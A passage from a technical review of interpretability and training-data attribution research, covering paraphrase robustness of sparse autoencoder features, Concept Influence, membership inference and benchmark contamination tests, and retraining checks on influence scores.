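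Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained these autoencoders at different sizes on layer 8 of GPT-2 and tested them on GPT-4o paraphrases that they had checked by hand. When they increased the size from 3,072 latents with k = 32 to 12,288 latents with k = 128, the average sensitivity of rare latents, those active 0.5 to 5% of the time, fell from 0.650 to 0.585. The average for latents active at least half the time fell less, from 0.998 to 0.956.

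They then varied the number of latents and k separately. The table shows the average sensitivity of rare latents:

| What varies | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| k (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Number of latents (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

The number of latents hardly mattered, but raising k lowered sensitivity by almost 15 percentage points. Raising k also improved reconstruction of the activations, so a researcher who judged the autoencoder by reconstruction alone would choose the setting with the least reliable rare latents. Longer training had an even larger effect, lowering the largest autoencoder's sensitivity from 0.793 after 200,000 tokens to 0.585 after 10 million.

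Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to many latents scoring close to the cutoff. A latent's margin is its score minus the highest score that misses the top k. If a paraphrase pushes the margin below zero, the latent drops out, even if the rest of the representation barely changes. Among the latents with the smallest margins, 94.1% dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those with the largest. In an autoencoder that instead gives each latent its own threshold, the rates were 61.8% and 1.5%.

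The average may be lower partly because a larger k lets weaker latents count as active, and weak latents are the easiest to lose. The lower average therefore doesn't show that strongly active latents have become less reliable. Someone testing a sentiment latent should record how far its activation is above the cutoff on each original text, because a latent that barely made the cutoff will often drop out for reasons unrelated to sentiment.

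The proposed repair adds a penalty while the autoencoder trains:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{rank}}=\lambda\,\operatorname{mean}_i\,\max\big\{0,\;\gamma-\big(u_i(x')-B(x')\big)\big\}$$

The average covers the latents that were active on the original text. uᵢ(x′) is latent i's score on the paraphrase, and B(x′) is a smoothed average of the scores just below the cutoff. The penalty applies whenever uᵢ(x′) is not at least γ above B(x′), and λ sets its strength. On 1,712 pairs not used to choose the settings, the sensitivity of rare latents rose from 0.467 to 0.555, while reconstruction error rose only from 0.880 to 0.888. The effect was small in two newer models. Sensitivity rose from 0.929 to 0.946 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and fell from 0.647 to 0.639 in Gemma-2-9B.

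The repaired latents seem to be more active in general, with little gain in distinguishing a paraphrase from another text. With the repair, the rate at which a latent active on one text was also active on a paraphrase of it rose from 0.690 to 0.755. In a control that used paraphrases of different texts, the rate rose from 0.452 to 0.507, an increase about 85% as large.

The high rate for mismatched texts may come from averaging the activations over all the tokens of a text before running the autoencoder, which was trained to reconstruct activations from single tokens. Averages of many tokens probably resemble one another more than the tokens themselves do. A sentiment test should score each token separately and include distractors with the opposite sentiment, which would be harder to tell apart from the original text than texts on unrelated subjects.

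### Latents that change between training runs

A latent may also depend on the random seed used to train the autoencoder. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 layer, changing only the seed. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between their directions. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many reappeared in nearly all of them, and a smaller group in almost none.

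The latents that almost never reappeared responded mostly to surface form, such as punctuation, capital letters and fragments of words. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for the latents that nearly always reappeared. For "phrase", the figures were 4.1% and 32.0%. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy.

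A paraphrase usually changes word fragments, so latents that respond to them should often stop activating. A latent that detects the string "dull" would be right to do so, but it would not qualify as a sentiment feature. Gerasimov and colleagues measured whether latents reappear across seeds, not whether they survive paraphrase, so the link between the two is an inference. The latents that rarely reappeared were active on only 0.18% of tokens on average, below the range that Huang and colleagues included in their averages.

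The rarely reappearing latents had little effect on the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the others. But together they spanned nearly the same region of activation space in every run, so they weren't just noise. Each run divided that region differently. If a sentiment latent fails the rewording test, the model may still represent sentiment in a direction that this autoencoder has split among several latents. Scoring a mean-difference direction on the same texts would show whether the autoencoder or the model caused the failure.

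### Which training texts formed the feature?

Even if a sentiment feature passes all these tests, a researcher can't tell from them which training data it came from. A model trained on film reviews and another trained on hotel reviews might both learn a direction that separates praise from complaint and survives rewording.

A training text with a high feature score didn't necessarily help to form the feature, since a review the model never trained on can score just as high. A text that doesn't express the feature may also have helped to form it, much as sentences without a grammatical construction helped a model learn that construction in the study by Dai and colleagues.

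The missing link is how each training text changed the feature through the model's weights. Kowal and colleagues estimate this with Concept Influence, which puts the feature's gradient in place of the query's:

$$I_v(z)=-\nabla f_v(x)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z),\qquad f_v(x)=v\cdot a(x)$$

Here x is a test text on which the model computes the feature. Removing a training text z that raised the feature should lower the feature's value, so the minus sign gives such a text a positive score. Kowal and colleagues omit the minus sign, so their scores have the opposite sign.

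The direction v doesn't refer to any particular text, but the formula still does. By the chain rule, the gradient of the feature is:

$$\nabla f_v(x)=J(x)^{\top}v$$

J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the model's parameters, and it depends on every word of x. Two negative reviews with the same feature value can therefore be traced to different training texts. Kowal and colleagues average the gradient over several test texts, which are the model's own replies that a judge rated highest for the trait under study. They found little difference between using one reply and five, which suggests some robustness, but the replies weren't rewordings of one another.

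Concept Influence might still reduce word matching. Parameters in the layers above the feature can't affect its value, so they drop out of the score, which removes some of the word matches that Grosse and colleagues found in the upper layers. But the score still includes the layers below the feature, and a word that x shares with a training text can raise the score through those layers.

Kowal and colleagues tested the method by removing high-scoring texts and fine-tuning again. On all four of their synthetic datasets, this reduced an "evil" trait in Qwen2.5-7B more than removing texts selected using ordinary influence functions. On three of them, the two methods' scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45, so changing the target of the gradient changed the ranking a lot.

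The method isn't faster. The times below are for scoring 1,000 training texts and leave out the cost of computing the inverse Hessian:

| Method | What it computes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Effect on the query's loss | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Effect on the feature's value | 1,170 |
| Projection Difference | Feature score of the training response minus that of the model's own response | 142 |
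| Vector Filter | Feature score of the training text | 57 |

The paper reports speedups of 8.2 and 20.4 times for the last two methods. Kowal and colleagues derive these methods from Concept Influence by replacing the inverse Hessian, and then the matrix that links the test text to the training text, with the identity matrix. This removes the test text from the formula, so rewording it can't change the result. But it also removes the estimate of how training on z would change the model.

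Vector Filter is the dot product from the start of this section, applied to a training text. It has the same weaknesses as the feature, so a review like "This movie bored me" would rank too low. Using Vector Filter to choose the safest 5% of a real dataset of assistant conversations still gave the best balance between safety and following instructions. On the dataset of mathematical mistakes, Vector Filter sometimes failed to identify the harmful examples.

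The claim that Concept Influence matches surface wording less than ordinary influence functions do rests mainly on one example. The query was a reply that gave violent advice about revenge and mentioned identity verification, privacy and freedom of speech laws. The researchers grouped the training texts by the autoencoder latents they activated. Ordinary influence functions ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences highest, while Concept Influence gave high ranks to groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

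They then removed whole groups of texts from the same dataset and retrained the same model. Removing the groups chosen by Concept Influence again had the stronger effect, mostly when they removed 25 to 80% of the data. This shows that those groups mattered more for the trait, but the experiment didn't measure how many words the chosen texts shared with the query. A more direct test would be to rewrite the reply about revenge without its legal vocabulary, keep the violent advice, and compare how much each method's list of training texts changes.

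## Comparing exact and reworded text to detect memorisation

Researchers testing for memorisation look for dependence on exact wording, which counted against an influence score or a feature in the tests described so far. If a model has memorised the review "The film was dull, and I left before the end", it should treat that sentence differently from "The movie bored me, so I walked out early". It should treat the two much alike if it has only learned how people complain about films.

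Most of these tests are forms of membership inference, judging whether a text was in the training data without looking at the data. Texts in the training data are called members, and all others are called non-members. Researchers usually report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

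### Neighbourhood comparison

The simplest test counts a text as a member if the model's loss on it is low. But a cliché has a low loss whether or not the model has seen that particular copy. Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, corrected for this with neighbours, which are copies of the text with one word replaced. The method has five steps:

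1. Give BERT the text with one word partly erased, by randomly setting about 70% of the numbers in its vector to zero. BERT keeps a hint of the word, so it is less likely to replace "great" with "bad".
2. Repeat this for the other words, and keep the 100 most suitable replacements as neighbours.
3. Compute the loss of the model under test on the text and on each neighbour.
4. Subtract the neighbours' mean loss from the loss on the text.
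5. Count the text as a member if the difference is below a threshold γ.

$$d(x)=L(x)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\tilde x_i)$$

Here x is the text and the x with a tilde is a neighbour. The losses in this invented example are in nats per token, the unit that natural logarithms give:

| Text | Loss | Losses of four neighbours | Mean | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film was dull, and I left before the end. | 2.6 | 3.4, 3.6, 3.3, 3.7 | 3.5 | −0.9 |
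| It was a great film. | 1.5 | 1.7, 1.6, 1.8, 1.7 | 1.7 | −0.2 |

With a threshold of −0.5, only the review counts as a member. A test based on loss alone would have picked the cliché first.

Mattern and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on half of a dataset and used the other half as non-members, so the two groups had the same dates and style. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of non-members, the neighbour test correctly flagged 8.29% of members among news summaries and 2.32% on Wikipedia, compared with 3.50% and 1.06% for loss alone. Comparison with a reference model, here a second GPT-2 trained on other texts from the same source, worked much better, flagging 18.9% and 11.7%. Neighbours are a weaker substitute when such texts aren't available.

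The method is worse at detecting texts a model saw in pretraining. In *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025), it had a respectable AUC of 0.66, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of non-members, it detected only 0.8% of members, slightly fewer than random guessing would.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter evaluation on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where they could, on date and quality. As a check, they trained a classifier on only the words of each text. It scored 0.50, so vocabulary alone didn't reveal the members. Neighbourhood comparison averaged 0.59 over four model sizes, and 0.55 on pretraining texts. The best of the 15 methods that needed no labelled examples reached 0.68. It used no rewording and instead compared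 the model's loss on a text with how far a standard compression program could shrink that text. *CheckMIABench* (2026) labelled texts as members or non-members according to whether the model had reached them by a given training step, and current methods had limited success there too.

### The author's word usually fits better

A text can have a lower loss than its reworded neighbours simply because its author chose the words well. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, measured this effect with a public index that counts how often a sentence occurs in a model's training data. He took 92 sentences from the middle of well-known novels, replaced one word in each with a near-synonym, and confirmed that none of the edited versions occurred in the data.

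The original sentence had a lower loss than the edited version in 92 to 100% of the pairs, depending on the model. The typical gap was about 0.4 nats per token, which means tokens in the original were, on average, roughly one and a half times as likely as those in the edited version. If memorisation caused the gap, it should grow with the number of copies in the training data, but in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters it was about the same for sentences with one copy as for sentences with a hundred. A model trained on a lot of English assigns a higher probability to Jane Austen's "quite a week" than to "rather a week" even if it hasn't memorised the novel.

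A test that only checked whether each original scores better than its edited version would be right more than 90% of the time and would seem to detect memorisation very well. Neighbourhood comparison is less exposed to this error because non-members have neighbours too, but its threshold must be set using texts the model cannot have seen. If such texts have an average d of −0.4, then good word choice alone would account for 0.4 of the review's 0.9. Whether the remaining 0.5 is unusual depends on how much d varies among the non-members.

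Full paraphrases make the problem worse because they can also change structure and fluency, even when they pass the checks on meaning. Mattern and colleagues avoided them for that reason.

A reference model offers another control, because the general features that make a sentence easy or hard to predict affect both models' losses. Nik Khah compared OLMo 2 with Pythia, an older family of open models, on 747 sentences that appeared more often in one family's training data than in the other's. Within each novel, he checked whether the family that had seen a sentence more often also had the relatively lower loss on it. For the models with about 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation was −0.08, which has the expected sign but explains less than 1% of the variation. Using several reference models trained for the purpose works better. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks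 on large language models* (2025) reports that such attacks can succeed on pretrained models, but most researchers can't afford to pretrain even one reference model.

### Picking out the exact passage

Neighbourhood comparison needs the model's loss, which companies often keep private. In *DE-COP*, Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024) use only the model's answers. They have a language model write three paraphrases of a book passage, then ask the model under test which of the four versions is the exact text. Models tend to favour certain positions, such as option A, so they ask the question in all 24 possible orders. Thirty passages from a book give 720 answers, and the book's score is the share that are correct, which would be 25% by guessing. They then compare this score with the scores of books published after the model's training ended.

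The quiz fails if the paraphrases are easy to spot. Ten people who took it chose the right passage only 34% of the time, and they did better on the new books than on the old ones. But a model may detect signs of machine writing that people miss. The AUC for Claude 2.1 fell from 0.948 to 0.884 when ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases instead of Claude 2.0, so the higher score may have come partly from detecting the style of a related model. The paraphrases should therefore come from an unrelated model.

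Across five models that reveal token probabilities, the quiz had an average AUC of 0.921. A much cruder test, which compares a passage's loss with the loss on the same passage in lower case, reached 0.900 on these books but only 0.63 on the matched texts of Shi and colleagues. Those two scores came from different models, but the books were probably also easier to separate, because the suspect books were best-sellers from 2021 or earlier that people quote widely online, while the comparison books dated from 2023 or later.

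Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, applied the quiz to technical books from O'Reilly Media, whose chapters are mostly behind a paywall. The table shows how well the scores on paywalled text separated books published before and after each model's training cutoff:

| Model | AUC on paywalled text |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.56 |
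| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.54 |

Even a model that always recognises human writing would score about 0.5 here if it had trained on none of the books, because it would do equally well on both groups. This is true only if the paraphrases of older and newer books are equally easy to spot. They might not be, because the paraphrasing model could have trained on the older books and reworded them differently. However, the result held with two other paraphrasing models.

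Rosenblat and colleagues compared GPT-4o with GPT-4o Mini, which has the same training cutoff, to check whether differences in date explained the result. If changes in technical writing over time were the only cause, both models should have scored well. But smaller models also memorise less, so the comparison can't fully separate memorisation from date differences. The confidence interval for GPT-4o is wide, from 0.60 to 0.96, because the analysis covers only 24 books. The researchers also found that two supposedly unseen books were contaminated, so a publication date doesn't guarantee a clean control.

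Shi and colleagues measured the effect of poor matching between members and non-members. They drew new members at random from seven kinds of text, without matching them to the non-members in vocabulary, date or quality. The AUC of some methods changed by as much as 0.42, and the direction was unpredictable. On web pages about mathematics, the AUC rose by 0.29 for plain loss and fell by 0.31 for the compression method. The AUC of neighbourhood comparison never changed by more than 0.12. Comparing a text with its rewordings seems to cancel part of the difference in style between members and non-members, since the rewordings keep most of the text's style.

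The quiz also works much better on whole books than on single passages. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) applied it to 600 separate book passages, and the identification scores for GPT-3.5 were only about 58 to 63 out of 100.

### A quiz for test questions

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) adapted the idea to datasets in *Data Contamination Quiz*. Contamination means that test items have leaked into the training data, which can inflate a model's score on them. The quiz offers an original item, three versions in which GPT-4 has replaced some words, and the option "none of these".

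They handle position differently from Duarte and colleagues. First they give the model a quiz without any original items and record which positions it rarely chooses. Then they put the originals in those positions. The table shows GPT-4's answers to 100 questions built from AG News, a collection of news texts:

| Content of option B | A | B | C | D | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded item | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 71 |
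| Another reworded item | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 72 |
| Original item | 6 | 88 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The second row shows that the model doesn't choose an option just because it is new. But the original is also the only option that GPT-4 didn't write, so the table alone can't distinguish memory from a preference for human wording.

Golchin and Surdeanu tested whether models pick out original text just because a human wrote it. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two recent datasets. The models then picked out 70 to 87% of the originals they had trained on, but only 2 to 5% of other originals from the same datasets, so human wording alone did not explain their choices.

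The researchers report a range for the share of contaminated items. The upper end is the best score over all the rarely chosen positions. The lower end corrects it for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

The score is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of correct answers and p_e is how often the model chose the same position when no original was there. For the film reviews in the IMDB dataset, GPT-3.5 picked the original 55% of the time. Its reported range of 46 to 55% implies a p_e of 16%, since (0.55 − 0.16) / 0.84 is 0.46. The best of several noisy scores will tend to be too high, although Golchin and Surdeanu say their design avoids overestimation.

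In the evaluation by Shi and colleagues, this quiz had an average AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing, and reached only 0.54 even on the largest model, which had 32 billion parameters. The quiz may have worked earlier because the models had been trained on the test items shortly beforehand, whereas most pretraining texts appear only a few times among an enormous number of others. A high estimate for a commercial model therefore needs to be checked against results on similar items that the model definitely hasn't seen.

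### Scores on reworded benchmarks

Contamination can also show up in the answers themselves. A researcher asks each benchmark question in its original wording and in a reworded version, and checks whether accuracy falls. The difficulty is that rewording can make a question harder for any model. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026), the researchers therefore subtract the drop they find in a clean Llama 2 model:

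$$C=(A_o-A_r)_{\text{tested}}-(A_o-A_r)_{\text{clean}}$$

A_o is the accuracy on the original questions and A_r the accuracy on the reworded ones. If the tested model falls from 80% to 72% and the clean model from 55% to 50%, subtracting the clean model's drop reduces the gap from 8 percentage points to 3. The clean model should be about as capable as the tested one. A model that mostly guesses has little accuracy to lose, so subtracting its small drop would correct too little.

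One paper found that contamination rarely changed how models ranked. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* also found that rankings mostly stayed the same when questions were reworded. Contamination could still have inflated the scores, because a leak that helps every model equally doesn't change their order.

A drop in accuracy on reworded questions is hard to interpret without a clean model for comparison. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on 100 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional knowledge. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 points when the questions referred to things indirectly, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. Those two subjects also had high rates of leaked questions. But the study estimates that contamination adds only 3 to 5 points to accuracy per category, so much of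 the drop in law probably has another cause, possibly that indirect questions are harder.

Rewording also turns some wrong answers into right ones, which memorisation of the original can't explain. Faghih and colleagues argue from this that ordinary sensitivity to phrasing can look like contamination. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), accuracy on school science questions fell after paraphrasing, but the researchers hadn't checked whether the questions were in the training data, and some paraphrases were less faithful to the original.

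*SPENCE* (2026) tested models on questions that they had to translate into database queries. It ranked ten paraphrases of each question by how much their grammatical structure differed from the original, and accuracy fell considerably towards the most distant ones. Partial memorisation would produce a gradual decline, but so would more awkward wording in the distant paraphrases. Repeating the test on newly written questions would be a valuable control.

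If contamination causes the drops in score after rewording, older benchmarks should show them more often, since they have had more time to leak into training data. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* found a weak correlation in that direction (−0.33), but it was not statistically significant.

### Leaked paraphrases and near-duplicates

A contaminated model can also pass the test. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) trained models that answer questions about images on paraphrases of the test questions, chosen to share few word sequences with the originals. The models' scores on the original benchmark still rose. A model that has learned the answer to a question under several wordings may score equally well on all of them. Removing exact copies from the training data doesn't prevent this, since *Silicon Bureaucracy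 and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, partial solutions and online discussions can remain.

The control changes the test item's content, much as a distractor does. On one benchmark, a model not trained on the test items scored 44% on the original items and 52% on the altered ones, so the changes had made the items easier. A model trained on the original items scored 56% on them and 33% on the altered ones. The researchers report that the method also detected models trained on paraphrases.

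Near-duplicates make it unclear what membership means. If the training data contain a review that differs from the suspect one only by a comma, a strict definition counts the suspect review as a non-member, even though the model was trained on nearly identical text. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) proposes counting a text as a member if the training data contain any text within a chosen distance of it. A distance of zero gives the strict definition.

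Researchers filter their non-members, the texts meant to be absent from the training data. Shi and colleagues accepted a text as a non-member only if fewer than 20% of its 13-token sequences occurred in the training data. Rewordings also need to be checked against the training data. Nik Khah edited twelve famous lines by hand, and two of his edits were already in the training data because other people had written the same variants.

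### The check with famous quotations

Influence functions should also be able to find memorised passages. Grosse and colleagues tested this with six well-known passages that their AI assistant could complete, including the Gettysburg Address and the opening of *Anna Karenina*. They searched the training data without a keyword filter, and the top-ranked texts always contained the exact passage.

The check rules out the worry that influence scores might miss even obvious copying. It covers only clear cases because the researchers chose passages that the model could already recite, and the query and the top texts shared long strings, so BM25 would have found those texts too. It also included no unmemorised passages, so it can't measure how often a high-scoring exact match is a false alarm. Grosse and colleagues found no clear copying in the assistant's ordinary replies, but they acknowledge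 that the model may have memorised texts in subtler ways.

Famous lines are repeated unusually often in training data. The twelve that Nik Khah counted had a median of about 1,200 copies. When he used the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model to distinguish original lines from edited ones, the AUC was 0.83 for famous lines and 0.60 for ordinary sentences from novels. Comparing the same famous lines with newly written modern prose raised the AUC to 0.94, although the model's memorisation of them hadn't changed.

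Widely copied lines are also famous for their phrasing, so a low loss on them might reflect something other than exposure. The best evidence for memorisation is that the gap in loss between the famous lines and their edited versions grew from 0.55 nats in the smallest model to 0.93 in the largest, while the gap for ordinary sentences grew less. With only twelve lines, this evidence is suggestive at best.

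### Exposure to a text and the source of a behaviour

If the gap between a text and its rewordings is clearly larger than the gap for matched non-members, the model has probably trained on that wording or on something very close to it. The gap doesn't show which source the wording came from. Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential text for the opening of *Anna Karenina* was a review of a different novel, *The Dinner*, which quotes the line. Rosenblat and colleagues list a pirate library, a known collection of books and scattered snippets as possible sources of the O'Reilly text. The absence of a gap also doesn't show that the model never trained on a text, since sentences with hundreds of copies had hardly any detectable effect on Nik Khah's models.

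Detecting memorised text does not show where a general behaviour came from. Using their quiz, Golchin and Surdeanu estimated the contamination of IMDB's test reviews at about 82% for GPT-4. Even if that estimate is right, GPT-4 might judge films just as well without those reviews, because many other texts also pair words like "dull" with disappointment. A review can also help a model learn that pattern without the model memorising the review's wording.

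Comparing the loss on exact and reworded text also removes most of what the model learned from the text's meaning. For example, "The film was dull, and I left before the end" and "The movie bored me, so I walked out early" express the same opinion. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels most of what the model knows about that opinion and leaves what is specific to the wording. A model could therefore show a large gap for a review that contributed nothing to its ability to recognise sentiment, and no gap for the reviews that contributed the most.

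## Changing the training data and retraining to confirm the result

A researcher can test whether a review helped a model recognise complaints by removing or rewriting the review, retraining the model and checking whether it recognises complaints as well as before. Retraining measures the effect that an influence score only estimates.

### Why influence scores need checking

An influence score estimates the effect of a single training example. Researchers usually want to know the effect of removing hundreds or thousands of examples, which isn't simply the sum of their individual scores. *Rescaled Influence Functions* reports that the estimates tend to be too small for such removals when a model has many parameters relative to its number of training examples, even for a model as simple as logistic regression.

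Linear regression shows how this can happen. Each training example has a leverage h, which is how far the model's prediction for that example moves when the example's own target value moves by one unit. Suppose k examples have identical inputs, and so the same leverage. Removing all of them changes the parameters by:

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{true}}=\frac{\Delta\theta_{\text{estimated}}}{1-kh}$$

The numerator is the sum of the k influence estimates. With ten such examples and a leverage of 0.09 each, the true change from removing one is only 1.1 times the estimate, but the true change from removing all ten is ten times the estimate. The estimate is too small because its Hessian still includes the ten examples, which limit how far the parameters move.

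When the training data contains ten paraphrases of one review, removing one has little effect because the model learns much the same thing from the other nine. A researcher should therefore remove all ten together.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the training examples.

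### Running the check

The basic version compares sets of training texts:

1. Compute influence scores with one group of queries, and keep a second group, including reworded queries, for measuring the behaviour.
2. Select three sets of the same size: the texts with the highest influence scores, the texts with the highest BM25 scores, and random texts of similar length.
3. Remove one set at a time and train a new model on the rest, with the same settings and the same number of training steps.
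4. Repeat this with several random seeds, using the same seeds for every set.
5. Compare the loss of the behaviour across the three sets.

Removing the random set shows how much worse the model gets from losing that amount of text, and removing the BM25 set shows whether the influence scores identified any text that a word search would have missed. Dai and colleagues made both comparisons in their grammar study.

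The number of seeds needed depends on how much results vary between runs. By the same rule of thumb as for removing single examples, an effect twice as large as the standard deviation between runs takes about four runs per set to detect, and an effect equal to the standard deviation takes 16. Removing a large set usually has a bigger effect than removing one text, so the check needs few enough runs to be practical for small models.

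The researcher has to rewrite the selected texts and retrain the model to separate the effect of their wording from that of their meaning, because removing the texts takes away both. Suppose the most influential texts are unfavourable film reviews that contain "dull", each followed by the label "negative". The behaviour being tested is how accurately the model labels new reviews that use the word.

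| Change to the selected reviews | If the model learned from the judgement | If it learned from the word |
|---|---|---|
| Remove them | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| Paraphrase them without "dull" | About the same | Accuracy falls |
| Keep "dull" but not the judgement ("The film is about a dull knife") | Accuracy falls | About the same |

### Rewriting compared with removal

The influence formula also predicts what rewriting will do. Replacing a training text z with a new version z′ amounts to removing z and adding z′, so to first order the query's loss changes by:

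$$\Delta L(q)\approx\frac{1}{n}\big[I(z,q)-I(z',q)\big]$$

Suppose the original review scores 6, a paraphrase scores 5, and a version that praises the film scores −4 (these numbers are invented). Removing the original raises the loss by 6/n, replacing it with the paraphrase raises it by only 1/n, and replacing it with the praise raises it by 10/n. Replacing a text with one that contradicts it can therefore have a larger effect than removing it, because the replacement also adds a harmful text.

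The formula connects this check to the earlier test on training examples. If a paraphrase has the same influence score as the original, retraining with the paraphrase in its place should leave the behaviour almost unchanged. If the behaviour changes more than that, either the score was wrong or the change to the training data was too large for a first-order estimate.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* compares three interventions in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on prompts paired with responses. The researchers choose examples by their influence, then delete them, give them more weight or rewrite their responses. All three interventions use the same examples, so the choice of examples can't explain why their effects differ.

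They also track the effects throughout training, because an effect may not last. They point to Infusion, an earlier method that used influence estimates to edit training examples. It changed behaviour reliably only in image models, and its effects on language models shrank with longer training. A researcher who tests only one early checkpoint could therefore report an effect that later disappears.

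### Removing grammar and facts from the training data

Sindlinger and colleagues reversed the usual order by retraining before they checked the influence scores. They trained one model on the full data and another on data from which they had removed every sentence they could find with a known property, such as a reflexive pronoun. They kept the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. Then they checked whether the influence scores for these items ranked the removed sentences highly.

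They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, mostly from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. A second set of facts came from a model trained on Wikipedia. Precision at 10 is the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that have the property. The table gives the best precision of any influence method, for the largest Common Corpus model and for the Wikipedia model:

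| Property | Example | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, filtered data | Precision at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | 51% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
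| Facts, Wikipedia | The same kind | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

Guessing gives 50% on the grammar tests, and filtering lowered the model's accuracy to near or below that level for three of the four phenomena. The exception is "there", which is easy to learn. Its filter also missed about a fifth of the relevant sentences in a sample checked by hand.

The scores for reflexives could be right despite their low precision. A sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" counts as a miss because it has no reflexive pronoun, but it may well help a model choose "himself" over "herself" after "the boy". Sindlinger and colleagues judged most of the misses to be linguistically relevant. They didn't remove these sentences and retrain, so we don't know how much the sentences contributed.

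BM25 had a precision of 100% on reflexives because of how the researchers built the test. They ranked the training sentences by the score for the correct sentence minus the score for the incorrect one. In BM25, the words shared by the two sentences cancel out, so the ranking depends only on "himself" and "herself". The filter had also found its sentences by searching for reflexive pronouns, so both methods relied on the same words. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of which sentences influenced the model. BM25 matched the best influence method on questions and did worse on everything else.

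The influence scores also tracked particular words. Of the sentences with a reflexive that K-FAC retrieved for the largest model, 96% contained the same pronoun as the test item. For negative polarity items, 17% of the retrieved sentences had a different item of the same kind, such as "ever" instead of "anymore". The reliance on "himself" may be appropriate, since the test item tests that word. To find out, a researcher could replace "himself" with "herself" throughout the retrieved sentences, adjust the nouns to match, and retrain the model.

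Filtering had little effect on factual accuracy, which fell by less than 4 percentage points. The researchers removed all sentences that named both parts of a fact the full model knew, such as Warsaw and Poland. If one of the names was fairly rare, they also removed sentences that contained only that name. A model can sometimes guess an answer because it is common. Filtering by wording also misses text that states a fact in other words, so some statements of these facts probably remained. For example, a biography might name a town in one sentence and continue "She was born there in 1920" in the next.

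### How much could be chance?

The researchers trained each model with only one seed. The full and filtered models started from the same weights but saw their data in different orders, so some of the differences between them may be due to chance. For the smallest model, removing the sentences with reflexives even raised accuracy on reflexives, from 58.1% to 61.7%.

On Wikipedia, the filtered model got 261 facts wrong that the full model got right, and it got 158 right that the full model got wrong. Chance alone would make these two numbers about equal. By this rough estimate, chance could explain up to 158 of the 261 losses, which leaves about 100 that filtering caused.

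The true number is probably higher, because filtering can also produce gains. Sindlinger and colleagues explain that removing sentences about Warsaw can stop the model from wrongly choosing it as the capital of another country. Still, the precision for facts is calculated from these 261 items. If a fact was lost by chance, the full model may not have relied on the removed sentences, so errors in the influence scores don't fully explain the low precision.

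Retraining with more random seeds would settle this. The whole study took 1,730 GPU-hours, including failed runs. Repeating only the full and filtered models for facts would take a fraction of that time and would show which facts disappear in every run.

### Three templates as a rewording test

The fact tests contain a rewording test of their own. The benchmark, BEAR, states each fact with three templates, such as "X was born in Y", "X's place of birth is Y" and "The birthplace of X is Y". The model ranks a list of possible answers for Y. Sindlinger and colleagues counted a fact as learned only if the correct answer came first with all three templates, whereas BEAR's standard score averages over the templates:

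$$A_{\text{all}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_{i1}c_{i2}c_{i3},\qquad A_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{3N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_{i1}+c_{i2}+c_{i3})$$

Here N is the number of facts, and c is 1 if the model answers fact i correctly with that template and 0 if it doesn't. The two scores are equal only if, for every fact, the model is right with all three templates or wrong with all three. The gap between them measures how much the answers depend on wording.

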